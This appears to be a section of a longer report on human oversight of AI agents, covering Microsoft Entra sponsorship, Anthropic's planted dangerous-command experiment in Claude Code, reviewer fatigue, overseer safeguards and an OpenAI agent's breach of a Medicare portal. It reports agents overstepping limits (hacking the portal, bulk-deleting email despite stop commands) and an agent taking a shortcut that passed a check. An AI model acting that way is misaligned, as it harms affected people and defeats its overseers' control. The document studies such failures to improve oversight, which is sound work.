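
### Access that expires

The coordinator's agent needs access to personnel records. A company can grant this through an access package, a bundle of permissions that may have an end date. As the date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the company's policy allows it. According to Microsoft, the request may require a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access.

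The automatic expiry of access is the best part of the design, and it works like a time-limited guardianship order. A forgotten agent loses its access to the records even if no one notices that it was forgotten.

However, this protection covers only the permissions granted through the package. An agent also inherits some permissions from its blueprint, which the package's end date does not remove. A package without an end date does not lapse.

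The renewal also has a weakness seen in Nevada. The sponsor requests the extension and supplies the business reason, so the approver hears from the person who wants the agent to keep running. An agent can also request an access package for itself. An approver who knows nothing about safety certificates will probably approve a request that reads "still needed for compliance." The coordinator has little reason to think hard about the renewal either, because the reminders would stop the following week if the access lapsed.

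### When the sponsor leaves

The coordinator resigns a year later. Microsoft's own pages disagree about what happens next.

Microsoft's governance overview says sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager. Its *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says the same, but warns that without extra configuration the transfer happens "silently". Nobody tells the manager, and the agent keeps whatever permissions it had.

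Microsoft's setup instructions describe a less automatic process, in which the transfer is a task that an administrator can select when building a workflow for people who change jobs or leave. An earlier version of the instructions, from April 2026, listed only two tasks, both of which sent notification emails. According to Microsoft's technical reference, the transfer task works only if the departing employee has a manager recorded in the directory. Simform concludes that sponsorship transfers only through this task and reports that Microsoft documents no fallback for an employee without a manager.

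Entra may have both an automatic transfer of sponsorship and a configurable one, but a company would be unwise to rely on that. It could test this by creating an agent, disabling or deleting its sponsor's account, and checking who becomes responsible. Until then, it is safer to assume that sponsorship does not transfer unless an administrator has built the workflow.

Even a successful transfer may not help much. The coordinator's manager runs a department of forty people and may never have heard of the agent. If ten employees leave over two years with eight agents each, the manager becomes the sponsor of eighty agents without having chosen any of them. When a court replaces a guardian, it issues an order naming the successor, who almost certainly knows about the appointment. Microsoft recommends the notification emails so that the manager at least knows too.

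Suppose the safety rules change so that certificates last two years instead of three. The coordinator would have updated the agent, but her manager doesn't know it needs updating, so it goes on treating crane operators with expired certificates as qualified. The agent is still doing what the coordinator built it to do, and its access to the records is valid until the next renewal.

### A sponsor who can no longer log in

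According to the security firm Semperis, Entra's overview page can fail to show that an agent's sponsor has left the company. The page counts an agent as "unmanaged" if the sponsor's account has been deleted and the agent has no other sponsor or owner. If the account has only been disabled, the agent is left out of that count because it still appears to have a sponsor.

This observation comes from Semperis, a vendor that sells a product for finding such agents, but it is plausible. Simform also writes that Entra does not automatically check for disabled sponsors, and Rencore, another software vendor, has a tool that counts an agent's deactivated owners. None of this is an independent test. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists no fix up to early November 2026, but Microsoft may have changed the product without recording it there.

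A company can check whether any sponsors have left by comparing its list of sponsors with its list of disabled accounts, much as Clark County's court reviewed its old files. Listing a sponsor who no longer works at the company is more dangerous than listing a ward who no longer needs supervision, as the court did.

### Finding agents that nobody needs

Microsoft is testing a policy that would remove many abandoned agents. It notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Bradley (2026) explains in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* that administrators have to switch the policy on, but it requires no premium licence and lets them exclude seasonal agents. They can also choose who receives the warnings if there is no owner to notify.

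This should reduce the number of unused accounts that an attacker could take over. But the policy only detects inactive agents, so it would miss the construction company's problem, because the coordinator's agent still works and signs in every night although nobody is paying attention to it.

Another feature in preview comes closer to the annual review in guardianship law. It lets administrators require someone to reconfirm an agent periodically, set a minimum number of sponsors, and choose what happens after a grace period. In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers that such reviews were still manual and that the company planned to automate more of them (Microsoft, 2026).

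If the company sets the policy to disable any agent that nobody reconfirms, a neglected agent will stop instead of continuing to run. But the coordinator's manager can reconfirm the agent without knowing what it does. Keeping it looks safer to the manager, because disabling it might break something that a sponsor cannot switch back on. A useful review would require the manager to find something out, such as which version of the safety rules the agent uses. The company should also test whether a disabled account counts towards the minimum number of sponsors.

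### What the register achieves

Entra gives companies a ready count of the agents they are supposed to supervise, while most state guardianship systems have no such count of their cases. The count covers only registered agents, so a company may have others. When a registered agent starts sending strange emails, the security team can look up and call its sponsor, who may know what the agent is for. An agent's access can also expire before anything goes wrong.

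It is much less clear whether having a sponsor prevents harm. In a post for Microsoft, Ngozi Nwoko, a product marketing director, says the benefits include finding orphaned agents and limiting how long access lasts. She gives no figures for how many agents customers have found this way, or how often a sponsor has stopped an agent before it did damage.

A large company could start collecting such figures. It could count how often sponsors disable agents and why, how many extension requests approvers refuse, and how many sponsors can describe what their agents do when called. It could then compare faults in agents whose sponsors are active with faults in similar agents whose sponsors have left. The share of agents with a sponsor would be a poor substitute, because Entra requires a sponsor when an agent is created, so the share would be high even if no sponsor ever checked anything.

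## What happened when people approved a coding agent's commands one by one

The sponsor of an agent in Entra may have to make a decision about it once or twice a year, while someone using Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can face one several times a minute. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it stops before running a command or changing a file and shows a permission prompt, which describes the action and asks the user to approve or refuse it.

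A prompt like this prevents harm only if users refuse the right requests. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether they do.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

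143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic tested auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is usually called approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many routine requests for approval. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and some of the drop may have occurred because those who got through 50 prompts were clicking faster from the start.

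Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since testers who had barely begun still missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Giving reviewers more breaks might, at best, get them back to catching one in six.

### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

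| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might want both, with a person reviewing whatever the check allows. In this experiment, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and that person would have caught 6 of them. This would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but the person would also have had to read all the harmless commands.

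If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise. A second reviewer is most useful when they notice what the first misses, which these testers rarely did.

The company could instead ask a person to decide only about the commands that the check blocks. If that person behaved like the testers, they would approve 800 of the 937. A real reviewer would presumably take more care over a command that came with a warning, but perhaps not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 44 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. An AI model approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the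 person. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the user's instructions, and people approved 46 per cent of them. The prompts described each action neutrally, without warning people that it might go beyond those instructions.

Claude Code's auto mode runs most commands without asking the user to approve them. When its check blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

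### Would developers do better on their own code?

Anthropic had a reason to want this result. It was explaining why auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers a week later, and it reported that users of auto mode in business teams were producing about 25 per cent more code changes. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain who chose them, so an outsider can't tell whether they resembled the ones Anthropic designed the check to catch.

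The article also does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is somewhat reassuring, because the version it describes wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. But that version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

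The testers had little at stake. The code was unfamiliar and wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they clicked could do any damage. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

People did much better in another part of Yan's experiment, where 34 participants had to approve every action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's instructions. But each participant made only 18 decisions, about actions described in plain language, and should have refused seven of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones. Dangerous commands are presumably rare in real work too, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect. Yan's seven actions were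 also fairly mild. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved, and some of them may have wanted the call made.

Developers' own accounts fall in between. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If that is true, developers at work should catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but people tend to overrate their own care. One interviewee complained that the agent was no longer faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

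Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because an AI model graded the harm and auto mode was optional, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

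### When 97 per cent approval is correct

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article gave the figure as 93 per cent, so refusals seem to have more than halved. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve commands without reading them. That is likely, but most commands are harmless, and someone who read every one might approve 99 per cent. The rate may also have risen because the agent improved between the two articles.

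We can't tell from approval rates alone whether a reviewer was careless or was careful and had a good agent, just as we couldn't tell from Nevada's one-sided hearings how many petitions deserved to fail. The planted command is better evidence because everyone agrees on what the tester should have done.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands by hand, so for them an automated check would not replace manual review. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point either used a mode that skips the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 of them, the user had let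 the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had told the user too little.

### Why people reject more plans

Before a large task, Claude Code can show the user a plan and ask for approval. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, thirteen times the rate at which they reject single commands.

One explanation is that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A plan also gives them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval requests used in commercial agents and finds that plans are among the most informative, while the most common kind, a single line showing a command, is among the least informative.

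Better information seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. For example, an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals might ask to send a file containing the individual invoices. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55 per cent of the bad requests. Others, who saw the original instructions, the history of the file and a statement of what sending it would do, approved 24 per cent. They also took about twice as long, typically 33 seconds per decision, and turned down slightly more of the good requests. At that pace, a reviewer with three hundred requests a day, rather than the volunteers' twelve, would need to concentrate for almost three hours without a break.

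But people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They planned with their agents over several rounds, partly because changing a design is easier before the code exists. One developer would ask an agent why it needed two classes (units of code) or why it had arranged the folders in a certain way. A developer who rejects a plan because of its folder structure is paying attention, but might still approve a well-organized plan that deletes the wrong database.

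Anthropic gives no breakdown of why users reject plans, so we can't tell from the 39 per cent figure whether they would notice a dangerous one. The comparison would be fairer if someone planted a dangerous step in a plan, as the experimenters did with the commands.

Even after a person approves a plan, the agent may not follow it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done, and rarely watched it work. A company that replaces two hundred command prompts with one plan therefore still needs something to check the commands. The automated check could do that while a person spends ten minutes on the plan, which seems more promising than asking the same person to do both.

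### What the testers were missing

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, observe enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. A permission prompt gives the user some control and lets them intervene in time, since they can refuse a command before it runs. It does little to help them understand the system or observe its actions. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, but they were working on code they didn't know and had to judge one step at a time.

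Passi and Singh base their account on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing AI agents on ordinary lab tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. A prompt to approve the analysis would have given them no reason to refuse.

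Knowing the subject can make checking quick. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had an agent classify when a fly's legs were on the ground. He first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. Ryo could check this in a moment because he knew how flies walk, but the graph would have meant nothing to most people.

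Showing the overseer everything does not ensure oversight, because the full record can be too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record of them ran to 7,230 words. Hardly anyone would read that much to check the names of two cities.

Passi and Singh say that companies that build agents tend to add ways for people to intervene but neglect the knowledge and observation that would make intervention useful. They say this happens because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a clear account of what the agent has done. The result is nominal oversight, in which a person formally supervises the agent but lacks what they need to change the outcome.

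People with the right knowledge can still stop an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a human reviewer refusing an agent's harmful contribution to a software project. The reviewer maintained the project, so presumably knew the code and cared what happened to it, which can't be said of Anthropic's testers.

### Do overseers lose their skills?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's work does less of that work themselves, and may gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about automation in 1983, writing that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less ready when it fails. Losing a skill would be harder to recover from than approval fatigue, which might pass after a night's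 sleep.

Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied were already reviewing work they barely understood. One struggled to change a font size in code that an agent had written. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the agent's code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." However, these developers were unfamiliar with the code, which is different from losing a skill they once had.

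The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from medicine, and it is weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures did not fall significantly. A company would be sensible to watch for skill loss among overseers, which is plausible but not established.

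Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent partway through a long task asks the user to authorise actions. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out adaptation.

Mitchell and colleagues also see a risk in how agents are trained. Developers often use people's approval as a signal when they train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed this.

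Auto mode may reduce fatigue but worsen skill loss. A user who no longer sees routine prompts has more attention to spare but less practice. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code hands the decisions back to that user, probably when they are harder than usual.

### When the agent's maker also runs the check

Auto mode's check is partly independent of the agent, because Anthropic's engineers strip out the agent's explanations before the check runs so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. A Nevada guardianship commissioner, by contrast, relied heavily on the petitioner's own account. Without the agent's explanations, the check can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of the computing job it proposes to cancel. Anthropic has since given the check some facts from other sources, such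 as whether the destination for code the agent proposes to send is public or private.

But Anthropic makes the agent and wrote the check's standard rules, so the check is not independent of the company. In the version Anthropic's engineers described, the check also ran on one of the company's models. Two models from the same company may share weaknesses, so the check could miss a mistake for the same reason the agent made it.

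Anthropic also decides how strict the check should be. A strict check interrupts people and makes the product less pleasant to use, while a lax one lets through damage that mostly affects customers. Anthropic would suffer too if its agent wiped a customer's database, so its interests overlap a good deal with the customer's, but they are not the same. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee it, and there is no obvious reason to apply this to employees but exempt companies.

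Anthropic's 89 per cent figure is much stronger evidence of quality than Yvonne Murphy's assurance that her home-care company charged reasonable rates. But it can't show whether Anthropic would tell customers promptly if the check got worse, or would choose the level of strictness customers would have chosen.

Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the check with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour and report what the check missed. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested it again, partly on examples that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of examples, the share of dangerous actions that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is real outside scrutiny, although Anthropic arranged it and reported the results itself. Passi and Singh want organisations to insist on a right to independent assessment, and on access to the records of any incident,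 before they adopt an agent system.

Going back to asking people to approve each command would be a poor way to gain independence, because the testers were independent of the check and still approved 910 dangerous commands. A large customer could keep the check and pay for its own tests, using commands that matter to its business. For the riskiest actions, it could add a second check built on another company's model, though that might miss some of the same dangers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

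Auto mode also changes what a named overseer can fairly be held responsible for. Suppose an employer names an employee to oversee a coding agent, and auto mode's check lets through a command that deletes customer records. The employee never saw the command, and Anthropic wrote the check and can change it. But the employee may have been able to forbid certain actions or require manual review for that database. It would be fairer to hold the employee responsible for those settings than for a command that only the check reviewed.

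## Safeguards that would make a named overseer effective

An employer that holds an overseer responsible for an agent's settings should also give that overseer a fair chance to get them right. The seven cases failed at different points, and the people who might have acted usually had enough warning.

| Case | What went wrong | What people knew at the time | Who could have acted | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
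| Parks, Nevada | The court approved petitions on thin or false evidence | Lasco's medical certificate had no examination date | The guardianship commissioner | A lawyer for everyone facing guardianship |
| Murphy and Fierle | Guardians profited from decisions about their wards | An examiner warned of Murphy's conflict; clerks had Fierle's invoices to a hospital | The judges | Disclosure orders and a stricter Florida law |
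| GAO's cases and New York City | Nobody compared guardians' reports with wards' lives | Zbiegniewicz had complained to her guardian for years | Examiners and the judge | Two new court posts and very little money |
| Spears, California | The order continued without a proper test of whether she needed it | She objected in 2014 and 2016 | The judge and her lawyer | A new burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an order |
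| EU AI Act | A deployer can choose, pay and penalise its own overseer | A leaked draft had protected overseers who declined to use a system | EU lawmakers | Rules on competence and authority, from December 2027 |
| Microsoft Entra | A sponsor can leave, or inherit an agent unawares, while it keeps running | The directory records which accounts are disabled | Administrators and managers | Expiring access and optional reviews |
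| Claude Code | Most testers approved a dangerous command | The command was on the screen | The testers | An automated check |

In the guardianship cases, the person with the decisive information often couldn't act on it, and the person who could had reasons to ignore it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the command even though they had both the information and the power to act on it.

The evidence on AI is thinner. The EU's rule does not apply yet, and there seems to be no published case of harm from an absent Entra sponsor, so those two rows describe design weaknesses. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that research on human oversight of AI consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Support for the safeguards below therefore comes mainly from guardianship and short experiments, and hardly any of it shows that a safeguard reduced harm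 at a working company.

### Who appoints and pays the overseer

A company can avoid a conflict like Fierle's by placing its overseers in a risk or audit department that appoints them, appraises them and sets their pay. Overseers there would be further from the work, and may mistake the usual jump in claims after a hailstorm for a fault. The guardianship cases are good evidence that such conflicts do damage, but no court moved control of a guardian's pay elsewhere and measured what happened.

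Disclosure would take very little effort, since the register that names an agent's overseer could also list who evaluates the overseer and whether the overseer helped build or buy the agent. The evidence that disclosure works is mixed. Payments to Murphy's company stopped after one disclosure order, but the judge in Ventura County knew of the conflict and approved the bills anyway.

### Enough time, and evidence from outside the agent

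Capping each overseer's review hours would prevent the kind of overload that New York's examiners face. This would work better than capping the number of agents per overseer, because some agents need far more attention than others. The company would estimate how much review each agent needs and start no new agents once its overseers had no hours left.

Agents with similar accuracy may need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, one system needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of 96 reviews a day for a company running a thousand tasks daily. A cap would force a company to hire more overseers or run fewer agents, which would reduce the savings expected from agents.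 The guardianship record supports having a cap but does not show how high it should be.

Overseers also need evidence that the agent did not write, such as a bank record, a customer's photograph or a phone call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) includes this in its definition of "verifiable", which requires that someone be able to check an agent's success and important side effects using evidence outside the model's own account.

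An overseer needs more than a clearer display of the agent's own account. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read the usual log of an agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

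An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent's work is sound. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left silent defects, which are faults that cause no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault, and some misread that evidence when they had it.

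Gathering outside evidence takes time, but the support for using it is fairly good. Volunteers in Hossain's experiment approved fewer than half as many bad requests when they saw the background to each one, though the experiment was small and the requests were artificial.

### Someone to argue against approval

In Clark County, the lawyers who now represent people facing guardianship defeated a quarter of the petitions in one year. A company could likewise have someone argue against any hard-to-reverse request, such as cancelling a batch of insurance policies, before the overseer decides. This roughly doubles the staff time per request, so it suits only a few requests.

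Nevada's result is probably the best real-world evidence for any safeguard here, although the court made other changes in the same period. It may not carry over fully to companies. A Legal Aid lawyer is motivated by a client who wants to go home, but an employee assigned to play the critic has no client and may soon stop making a real effort. Letting the critic phone a few of the customers whose policies are at stake might provide some of that motivation.

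### Planted tests and outside audits

A planted test is a harmless fake of a dangerous request, inserted among real ones to check whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic used the method once, on 1,053 testers, and GAO did something similar with its two invented applicants. A deployer could run planted tests every day for as long as it uses the agent.

Someone outside the overseers' team would write the test requests, because a department that wants a good score can plant obvious fakes. The writer would preferably alter real cases that went wrong. The software would ensure that approving a test request had no effect. The company would publish how many tests it ran, what share its overseers caught, and how often they refused ordinary requests.

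The tests take up review time, and overseers may resent being tricked. The company should tell them that the tests exist and should not discipline anyone over a few misses. An overseer who catches 60 per cent of errors in the long run could easily score anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent on 40 tests in a month, just by chance. The combined score of five overseers, based on 200 tests, would be much steadier. Both earlier exercises exposed serious weaknesses that nobody had measured, so planted tests are good at finding poor review. It is not known whether publishing the results would improve the review.

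An outside auditor can find problems that planted tests miss. The auditor would choose its own sample of approved actions, contact the people affected and look at the overseers' workload and targets. Outside testing of the agent alone would cover none of this, and even that is uncommon. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) cites an MIT index of 30 leading agents, 23 of which had no third-party testing.

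Auditors in Texas and in Orange County, Florida, found problems that courts had overlooked, but audits cost money and require access to confidential files. If the company picks and pays the auditor, the same conflict of interest arises, so a regulator could assign auditors in rotation.

### A complaint route for the people affected

Complaints about an agent should go to a person who can reverse its decision, not back to the agent, the way Zbiegniewicz's complaints went back to her guardian. Zhu and Cai point out that the people an agent affects may never have chosen or operated it, and argue that these people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy.

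An insurer could print a phone number on every decision letter and count how many calls changed a decision. Counting calls received would have the same weakness as counting Pennsylvania's court alerts. Many complaints will be mistaken, and answering them takes staff time, but the guardianship cases show that complaints can contain information missing from the official reports. People who don't know that an agent handled their claim may not call, so the overseers still have to check cases that nobody has complained about.

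### Ending, stopping and protecting the arrangement

Entra already lets some of an agent's permissions lapse. The overseer's appointment could lapse too, perhaps every six months. To renew it, the overseer would write down what the agent does and describe the last request they refused. If nobody could do this, the agent would stop. That could leave customers without service over a holiday weekend, so the company would need early warnings and staff who can take over. There are no figures on how well this kind of expiry works, and renewal can become a formality.

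An overseer should also be able to stop the agent without suffering for it. The company could charge the cost of a pause to a central budget, so the department head has less reason to be angry, and forbid managers to hold the pause against the overseer unless he or she acted in bad faith. Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, and on a busy day they could be expensive. This safeguard has the weakest evidence of all, because the guardianship cases include many people whose warnings had no effect but few who were punished for warning, and EU lawmakers dropped their version before anyone could try it.

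The overseer also has to be able to stop the agent. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk. She sent it stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process by hand. A stop should cut off the agent's access from outside, without relying on the agent to obey a message.

The rest of the overseer's role needs the same protection. An agent should not be able to edit its log, raise its own limits or choose which overseer receives a request. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat the overseer as a target whom attackers might bribe or threaten. They add that a powerful agent that has been hacked could try to evade oversight. They apply standard security methods and do not run an experiment, so their work shows where an attack could come from but not how likely one is. The protection takes engineering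 time and makes the system somewhat less convenient. For example, if the software assigns requests at random, a roofing specialist will not always get the roofing claims.

### The Medicare breach and reports to outsiders

Most of these safeguards operate inside the company, where a serious discovery can remain for weeks before outsiders learn of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct a breach by an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public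 and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the next day, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach.

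83 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach for up to 54 of those days, and a duty to report would not have helped then. For at least the other 29, OpenAI knew that a government server would carry out instructions from strangers, but the people who ran the server did not. An overseer at OpenAI could have reported the breach to a manager on 12 August without making the portal any safer.

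According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI would report incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

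Companies that investigate before they report will tend to report late, even if they are honest. A better rule would let the overseer send the affected organisation a short preliminary notice within a few days, without a manager's permission, and provide the details later. Some notices would be false alarms. The organisation also needs a contact who expects such notices, not just a public inbox that staff check once a day.

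Late reporting also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). None of this is law yet. The government has accepted recommendations that officials consider reporting deadlines, but the recommendations do not set any, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts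 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### An insurer with 400 agents

Suppose an insurer uses 400 agents to handle home insurance claims, and each agent takes 50 consequential actions a day, such as paying a claim, refusing one or sending a surveyor. Five overseers each have six hours a day to review these 20,000 actions. At two minutes an action, reviewing them all would take about 111 overseers. The five can review 900, or 4.5 per cent. Even if they caught half the mistakes in the actions they read, they would catch only about 2 per cent of all the mistakes.

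The insurer could start by reducing what the agents can do. Under the new limits, an agent could request documents, send a surveyor and pay up to $3,000 if the amount matches a contractor's invoice. It could not refuse a claim, cancel a policy or change a customer's bank details. The insurer's claims staff would handle those, and the overseers would decide on larger payments.

The insurer enforces these limits in the payment system rather than through instructions to the agent. The Meta researcher had told her agent to delete nothing until she said so, but according to Huang its memory system dropped the instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends human checkpoints where stepping in can still change the outcome, and warns that a refusal may come too late if the agent keeps working in the meantime. The insurer's agents therefore take no action on a claim until an overseer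 has answered.

Overseers also approve plans that affect many claims. After a storm, the agents might propose paying every roof claim from certain towns without a survey. An overseer can compare the list of towns with the weather records and insist on surveys for old roofs. Someone who approved the same payments one by one could find each reasonable and never notice that the insurer had stopped inspecting roofs.

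With these changes, the five overseers might divide their 30 hours like this:

| Task | Number a day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger payments that need approval | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Plans | 2 | 90 | 3 |
| Random sample of completed actions | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Planted tests | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Customers' complaints | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Pausing agents and reopening claims | as needed | | 3 |
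| Total | | | 30 |

The overseers now check 160 individual actions a day, far fewer than 900, but they have time to compare each one with an invoice, a photograph or the customer's own account. The planted tests are mixed in with the sampled actions, so an overseer can't tell them apart.

Suppose over ten working days the overseers find 6 wrong actions in a sample of 1,000 and catch 60 of the 100 planted errors. They are probably missing about four in ten of the real errors too, so the true rate is closer to 10 in 1,000, or 200 wrong actions a day across all the agents. Without the planted errors, the insurer would have estimated 120 a day. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, 200 is too low.

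If four of the six errors turn out to be underpayments for water damage, an overseer can act that afternoon to stop every agent from settling such claims. The insurer can then search for earlier underpayments and pay the difference.

Random samples are bad at finding rare faults. If one action in 10,000 were wrong, there would be about two errors a day, but a month's sample of 2,000 would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including one. The payment limit keeps each such error fairly small, and a customer may complain about it.

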